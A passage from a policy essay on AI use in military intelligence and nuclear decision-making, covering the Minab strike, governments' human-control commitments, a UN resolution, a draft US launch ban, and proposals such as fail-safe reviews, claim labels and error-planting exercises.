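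Albergotti (2026) argues the opposite in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, citing former military officials and unnamed people familiar with the bombing campaign. They said the military was using AI mostly to find unknown or moving targets. The compound in Minab was fixed and well known, so it had probably been on a list that American staff had built over decades and military lawyers could examine. Analysts failed to recognise changes in satellite images, including new walls and a separate entrance, and either missed public information about the school or did not add it to the database. Albergotti argues that AI would probably not have made this error, because even an internet search could have revealed the school.

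A later Los Angeles Times investigation, which The Decoder summarises, found that an analyst had noticed the changes in 2019 and recorded them in a digital intelligence tool. But the tool was not connected to the official target database, so the note never reached commanders. Staff reviewed the building several times without updating its entry. The New York Times reported that the images they used were seven years old. The target database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement is years late.

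The best-supported explanation is outdated data, which is partly a human failure because people left the databases unconnected and the entry uncorrected. The evidence does not rule out a role for AI, since it is still unclear what Maven did with the entry. Albergotti's claim that AI would probably have caught the error is uncertain. A program that searched the internet or compared new images with old ones might have caught it, but one that relied on the same database would have repeated it.

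The reviews probably added little safety for a similar reason. People who check a target against the same outdated entry will tend to miss the same thing, as will advisers who all read the same summary. Military lawyers would have removed a school from the list, but only if they could see from the record that it was one.

The pace made independent checking harder. According to Albergotti, reviewers normally look at targets again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. To check 1,000 targets in that time, they would have to review 21 to 42 an hour. The number of reviewers is not public, and much of the work may have been done earlier, so this does not prove that anyone rushed. But a reviewer who noticed something odd was supposed to request a closer comparison of satellite images, which takes time.

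The military also has an optional process, called target vetting, for checking the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable, but it is unclear whether anyone started it. Shanahan, who once ran Project Maven, the Pentagon AI programme after which the system is named, said a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also said that targeting had withered as a career field for two decades, and that by 2017 he could barely find people for the work. If so, software was multiplying the number of targets while few people were qualified to question them.

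Palantir has since changed Maven so that it re-examines the underlying intelligence before recommending a target. This is a sensible response to Minab, but it will help only if Maven has access to newer or independent information. Nuclear planners also prepare strike options long in advance, so an outdated fact in one could survive repeated reviews.

### Which cases become public

The ship and school cases became public because the first nearly caused a confrontation and the second killed many children. Thousands of routine uses of AI leave no public trace. Secrecy hides most failures and successes, and the people who reveal a case usually have a motive. CNN's sources may have wanted to warn the public or embarrass a rival office, while Albergotti's may have wanted to protect a programme they believed in.

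Favourable reports have the same weakness. *Tech expert ‘embeds’ prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators* (Vincent, 2026) describes technical experts who, during the Iran war, built dozens of prototype apps with the staff of Transportation Command, which moves American troops and supplies. The information came from the command's own head of data and AI, and the number of prototypes does not show how many improved a decision.

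Associated Press' *As the Pentagon pushes for battlefield AI, some military leaders urge caution* (2026) named Admiral Frank Bradley, the head of Special Operations Command, in May among the uniformed leaders with reservations. In August he said that faster intelligence work with AI had made possible missions that special forces could not have carried out years ago, according to Defense One's *AI-enabled deception threatens future operations, raises chances of large conflict* (2026). An analyst in his own command had written the false ship report a few months earlier. AI can both help missions and introduce errors into reports, but there is no public count of how often it has done either.

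Claims about forecasting are even harder to judge. Fortune (2024) reported that the contractor Rhombus Power used generative AI to predict Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine four months ahead with 80 per cent certainty. The company also says it alerts government clients to imminent North Korean missile launches, a task close to nuclear warning. One correct forecast is weak evidence of accuracy unless the company also discloses the invasions and launches it predicted that never happened.

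Even a full count of AI errors would have to be compared with the errors staffs make without AI. In an invented example, a staff without AI writes 10,000 reports a year and makes a serious mistake in one of every 1,000, which gives 10 mistakes. With AI, it makes a serious mistake in only one of every 2,000 reports but writes 30,000, which gives 15. Each report is half as likely to contain a serious mistake, but commanders receive more reports that do. No military has published the real numbers, and nobody has counted the human errors that AI caught before they reached a commander.

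Journalists are also more likely to learn of false alarms than of missed threats. Officials investigated the ship report because they were about to act on it. If the chatbot had wrongly cleared a ship carrying nuclear components, no planes would have taken off, and CNN would probably have had nothing to report.

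## Promises of human control and proposals to make them work

Governments' promises to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons would probably not have stopped a report like the one about the Chinese ship, even in a nuclear crisis, because humans were involved at every step. Most of the promises keep the final decision to use a nuclear weapon in human hands, and few cover the warnings, target lists and reports that inform it.

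### What each promise covers

All the nuclear-armed states except Israel and North Korea, seven of the nine, have promised human control in some form. The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* collects the seven governments' statements. The table compares these statements with an American law, a draft law and a UN resolution. The NPT is the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which recognises five nuclear-weapon states and commits its other members not to acquire nuclear weapons.

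| Text | What people must control | Does it cover warning, targeting or advice? |
|---|---|---|
| United States, Britain and France, 2022 | "all actions critical to informing and executing" a decision on nuclear use | Yes, through "informing" |
| Joe Biden and Xi Jinping, November 2024 | "the decision to use nuclear weapons" | No |
| Section 1638 of the US defence act for fiscal 2025 | How weapons function, how orders are validated and how people carry them out | No |
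| Pakistan, statement to the UN | "nuclear weapons employment decisions" | No, but Pakistan endorsed the "informing" wording in 2024 |
| China, white paper of November 2025 | "all relevant weapons systems" | Unclear |
| UN General Assembly, December 2025 | Nuclear command, control and communications systems | Yes, inside those systems |
| India, February 2026 | "decisions regarding nuclear weapons" | Unclear |
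| Russia, report to the 2026 NPT conference | Human judgement must be decisive in the nuclear field | Unclear |
| United States, report to the 2026 NPT conference | "informing and executing the President's decisions" | Yes, through "informing" |
| US Senate committee draft, June 2026 | Any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon" | No |

The joint wording of the United States, Britain and France is the broadest. Pakistan also accepted it by endorsing the final document of a 2024 summit on military AI in South Korea. So four governments agree that human control extends to informing a decision, but there is no agreed definition of what that requires. The Pentagon's 2012 definition of a human in the loop, an operator who must select and authorise specific targets, makes sense for a weapon but not for a briefing. An aide who reads an AI summary aloud to the president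 is involved in informing the decision, and so is an aide who has first spent an hour comparing the summary with the original intercepts.

The American wording has also changed. In 2022 the Biden administration promised a human in the loop for "all actions critical to" informing and executing a decision. The Trump administration's report of May 2026 promises one "in all cases" but omits the phrase about critical actions. A strict reader could think that the older version required a person at each important step in preparing advice, while the newer one requires a person only at some point in the process. The officials who wrote the newer version may not have intended any difference.

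Congress took a less ambitious step in *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, which made it US policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the validation of orders and the principle of "positive human actions" in carrying out the president's decisions. For the earlier stages, Congress mainly saw opportunities, expecting AI to make early-warning networks more secure and planning more efficient. It also asked for "particular care" that the tools do not make strategic assets easier to compromise. The section contains no tests for AI tools and no penalties.

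The understanding between Biden and Xi covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, and neither country can verify that the other is keeping to it. The satellites used to count missile silos cannot detect whether software wrote the summary a leader reads. The Arms Control Association also finds no active talks among the major nuclear-armed states on putting the principle of human control into practice.

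Russia has objected to terms such as "meaningful human control" in international agreements because international law does not clearly define them. The objection is fair, though Russia may simply prefer to keep its options open. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025) finds broad agreement that humans should keep control, but no clear definition of which actions this covers. It adds that in China "nuclear command, control and communications" refers mainly to software and applications for technical systems, whereas the American definition also includes the infrastructure for warning, planning and decisions. Both governments could therefore promise human control of these systems but mean different things.

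### The UN vote and the review conference

Mexico led the UN General Assembly's first attempt to address AI in nuclear command. The Assembly adopted the resolution, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), on 1 December by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. It is not legally binding, but it "demands" human control and oversight of nuclear command systems and urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies affirming that these systems will not initiate decisions on nuclear use by themselves.

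The preamble comes closer to the problem of advice. In it, the Assembly worries about "induced distortions in decision-making environments" and shorter response times. It also mentions automation bias, but as a flaw in training data and algorithm design rather than the more familiar problem of officers trusting a computer's output too readily. The demands apply only to command systems, so an intelligence office would not breach them by writing a report with a chatbot and sending it to nuclear planners.

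No nuclear-armed state voted for the resolution. The United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea voted against it, while China, India and Pakistan abstained. *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (Mennesson and Harjani, 2026) reports several of their reasons. Russia thought the nuclear-weapon states should discuss the subject before the Assembly did. Pakistan argued that the text left out risks beyond command systems and ignored differences in how states manage those systems and what they disclose. China's reasoning was similar to that of the other nuclear-weapon states.

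In a joint statement, France's *Explanation of vote* (2025), the United States, Britain and France said they opposed the resolution because it did not sufficiently reflect AI's potential benefits. This is accurate, since the only benefits it mentions concern disarmament and related risk reduction. But it is a weak reason to vote against human control, especially as the same statement repeats the three governments' own broader promise about "informing" decisions. Mennesson and Harjani think the nuclear-weapon states wanted to avoid creating expectations about their conduct, which seems a better explanation.

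The United States objected more broadly to UN involvement. In its *Explanation of vote* on a companion resolution about military AI in general, it promised to reject "any and all efforts by the UN to assert control over AI". It had supported a similar resolution a year earlier (Klare, 2025, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*). The United States said it still welcomed discussions with other countries outside the UN.

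Some countries without nuclear weapons had doubts too. In a transcript of the United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025), Japan says it abstained because of the need to balance risks and opportunities. Switzerland voted in favour but thought the text ignored the specifics of human control in the nuclear field and might overstate how directly an AI error could cause a nuclear incident. Egypt regretted that Mexico had made the text much less ambitious to try to win over the nuclear-weapon states, which rejected it anyway.

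The NPT review conference of spring 2026 produced no commitment on AI in nuclear command. According to InDepthNews, only Russia had opposed language on the subject in earlier drafts, but negotiators then removed it. If that account is right, the United States, Britain and France were willing to accept some wording on AI a few months after voting against the UN resolution. The conference closed on 22 May without agreement, the third in a row to do so, though even an agreed text would have contained no commitment on AI. In *States Reaffirm Importance of Nonproliferation Treaty, But U.S.-Iran Dispute Blocks Consensus Outcome* (2026), the Arms Control Association attributes the failure to references to Iran's nuclear programme that the United States insisted on.

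Discussion has continued at the UN. *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) describes a three-day exchange in Geneva that June, the first UN gathering on military AI. In October the UN announced another initiative on military AI, according to ABC News' *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* (2026). On 4 December, WGAU's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026) reported a call for human control from the 75 countries committed to abolishing nuclear weapons. These countries can keep the issue on the agenda, but they have no nuclear command systems to change.

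### A ban on AI launch decisions

A law could bind the American armed forces more firmly than a diplomatic statement. On 10 June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2027, which would ban using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) explains that the draft would not ban AI from nuclear targeting. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed such a ban in a separate bill eight days earlier. The draft has no force unless both houses pass it and it becomes law.

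The prohibition would change little about current practice, since only the president can order nuclear use. Its main value would be to stop a future administration from building an automatic launch system. It would still allow a president to accept an AI recommendation in seconds, because a person would formally have made the decision.

Gillibrand's ban would apply at an earlier stage, to the plans from which a president chooses. But it could also remove useful checks, because nuclear planners might want AI to re-examine the intelligence behind old targets, as Maven now does. A narrower rule could forbid using AI to select nuclear targets but allow using it to check targets that people have chosen.

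Other parts of the draft could help more with AI advice. They cover autonomous weapons and military AI generally, and would require human supervision, a way to intervene, a fallback to manual control and records of the data and logic used to select targets. The committee also wants a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. If this included errors in AI-written intelligence reports, the Pentagon could begin to count mistakes that now become known only when someone talks to a journalist. However, staff might report fewer errors if they expected punishment. The Pentagon has also proposed cutting the budget of its operational testing office by two-thirds, although the draft would make that office responsible for testing these systems.

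Daryl Kimball, the Arms Control Association's director, argued in *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026) that AI's speed may endanger human oversight of both a decision and the plans behind it. He quoted the head of Strategic Command, who said in March 2026 that AI and machine learning were "now integral to USSTRATCOM's mission" and helped it interpret large streams of data. This statement goes further than the command's other public statements, which mostly describe plans and possibilities, but it does not make clear whether the results reach the people who write nuclear options.

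### Reviewing the whole system

A fail-safe review is an independent, periodic examination of how nuclear weapons and related systems could lead to accidental, inadvertent or unauthorised use. In the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, Isabelle Williams calls for new reviews that cover AI. Williams wants governments to examine intelligence analysis, cyber operations, targeting and decision support as well as command systems. Williams argues that it is unclear what human control means if leaders depend on AI-written assessments or have too little time to do without them.

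A review could trace one sentence in a presidential briefing back through every summary to the original evidence. This might reveal that apparently separate assessments from two offices came from the same model, which staff in either office might not notice.

Past cases give some support for such reviews. Blair wrote that a Pentagon investigation in the 1990s found an electronic back door through which hackers might have sent launch orders to submarines, and that the Navy then changed how crews confirm an order. Before the false alarm of 1979, NORAD had asked for a separate test computer, and an independent review might have strengthened its request.

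AI makes these reviews harder. A model can be replaced within months, as happened when the Pentagon dropped Anthropic, so a review may describe a tool that staff no longer use. Williams also doubts that reviewers can still assume that systems behave largely as designed or that existing tests are adequate. The people who build the most advanced models generally do not understand nuclear operations, and many nuclear operators do not understand the models, so a review team would need both kinds of expertise, as well as access to closely guarded secrets. It would have to repeat part of its work whenever an important model changed, which would be expensive and delay upgrades.

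### Labels and second assessments

If AI use in the assessments behind nuclear options were disclosed, as Shanahan proposes, readers would at least know when to ask questions. The West Point results suggest that a bare "AI-generated" label would not be enough. A more useful label would identify the source of each important claim, distinguish the source's content from the model's inferences, and record whether a person had read the original. In the ship report, such a label might have shown which document, if any, connected the cargo to a nuclear programme.

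No experiment has tested labels like these on nuclear staff. If a report contains 40 important claims and each takes three minutes to check, one analyst needs two hours. Staff have that time when they are writing a plan but not during a missile attack, so the labels have to be in place before the crisis. Anyone who condenses the report also has to keep the labels with the claims, or a doubtful inference may reach the president as a fact.

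Confidence labels could also mislead, because there have been too few nuclear crises to check whether a figure such as "80 per cent confident" is accurate. Words may be better than numbers if they give the reason for doubt, such as a single source or an old photograph.

Leaders should also be able to check AI conclusions against independent sources, as Higgins (2025) argues in *AI Should Help Nuclear Decision-Makers but Not Make Decisions*. Higgins suggests using several algorithms trained on different data and ensuring that early warning still works if the AI fails. The false alarms of 1979 and 1980 are good evidence of the need for independent sources, and the strike on Minab shows the danger of repeatedly checking a single outdated record.

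How two assessments are combined matters as much as having both. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that each of two independent warning systems misses 1 per cent of attacks and gives a false alarm in 0.1 per cent of peaceful moments.

| Rule for warning leaders | Attacks missed | False alarms in peaceful moments |
|---|---|---|
| One system alone | 1% | 1 in 1,000 |
| Both systems must agree | about 2% | 1 in 1,000,000 |
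| Either system is enough | 0.01% | about 1 in 500 |

Requiring both systems to agree almost eliminates false alarms but doubles the number of missed attacks. Accepting an alarm from either system almost eliminates missed attacks but doubles the number of false alarms. This trade-off is the always/never dilemma. Su and colleagues warn that fear of missing a stealthy attack could push states to integrate AI faster. States with that fear would also be tempted to accept an alarm from either system, despite the extra false alarms. If the systems' errors are related, as they may well be for two language models, requiring agreement prevents fewer false alarms than the table shows.

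A human second assessment avoids some of the overlap between models, but only if the second team works from the original evidence and writes its view before reading the AI's. This roughly doubles the analytical work. The two teams may also disagree, leaving a president who has six minutes to decide with no clear way to choose between them. Second assessments therefore suit planning and slow crises best. During an attack, it is more realistic to keep separate sensor feeds visible beside the AI's merged picture.

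### Exercises in which the tool is wrong

Exercises could get staff used to doubting a tool that usually works. Organisers would plant an error in one of the AI summaries, without telling players which, and see who noticed it, how long that took and whether the correction reached the decision-maker. They would also need rounds in which the tool was right and the players' first impression was wrong, or players would simply learn to reject its advice.

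A small experiment reported by Bahner, Hüper and Manzey in 2008 supports the idea. The 24 participants, working on a simulated industrial control task, checked an automated adviser more thoroughly if they had seen it fail during training. The training reduced the problem but did not remove it. The participants were not military officers, and a faulty machine diagnosis is easier to recognise than a mistaken reading of an opponent's motives.

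Senior people would also have to take part, because an exercise for junior analysts would not show what happens when a captain has to contradict a general who has already accepted the AI's conclusion. Officers also seldom practise questioning orders. The organisers would have to let the exercise stop if someone found the error, which commanders may resist because it uses up time meant for rehearsing the rest of the plan.

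The organisers must also keep planted errors out of live systems. NORAD failed to do this with a simulated attack in November 1979. An invented intelligence report would be even easier to lose track of, because people can copy it into other documents and a search tool may later retrieve it.

### AI training for staff and leaders

The Institute for Security and Technology, a research group in California, has started a programme that gives mid-career national security staff practical experience with AI. In *Two Black Boxes*, Murphy describes the first group's week in the San Francisco Bay Area and argues that AI developers and nuclear policymakers urgently need to understand each other's work. Such contact could close the knowledge gap that Williams describes, but it could also let companies promote their products to future customers.

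The evidence that general training helps is mixed. The West Point cadets resisted wrong AI advice better than the public, though perhaps not because of their training. In the nine-country experiment, people with a moderate background in AI switched their answers most. A short course could therefore make staff more confident without making them much better at finding mistakes.

Training officers on their own tool's failures looks more promising. Few duty officers can know a system as well as Petrov knew the Soviet satellite software, but they could study cases where their tool was wrong and practise working without it. The training would need updating with each new model.

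Presidents are harder to prepare, because nobody can require them to attend training. A short briefing before a crisis could still teach a president to ask where a claim came from, whether anyone had checked it without the AI tool, and what the evidence would look like if the claim were false. A president who tried an AI briefing in advance might also find faults in it, as Carter did with the handbook of attack options.

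### Crisis communication between states

Higgins also wants nuclear powers to define AI terms publicly, explain their policies and strengthen the crisis channels they could use to deal with AI mistakes. The Institute for Security and Technology has a related project, CATALINK, to build a global communication system that would keep working in a conflict. A government could use such a channel to tell an opponent that an alert came from a software fault, or to ask about a suspicious movement before software on either side labelled it an attack.

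Past events such as Kissinger's call to the Soviet ambassador in 1973 and the use of the India-Pakistan hotline in May 2025 are good reasons to invest in better communication links between rival states. But in the war game Proud Prophet, neither side believed what the other told it over the hotline. Better links help only if the people using them have some reason to trust what they hear, which is an argument for regular talks before a crisis.

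The main drawback of reporting false alerts is that a government that admits its warning software has failed also shows its opponent where the system is weak. The opponent may also suspect that the admission is a trick. States could begin by agreeing on standard wording for reporting a false alert without revealing how the software works. They would then have to make sure that messages reached the people watching the screens, which did not happen when Norway gave notice of its rocket launch in 1995.
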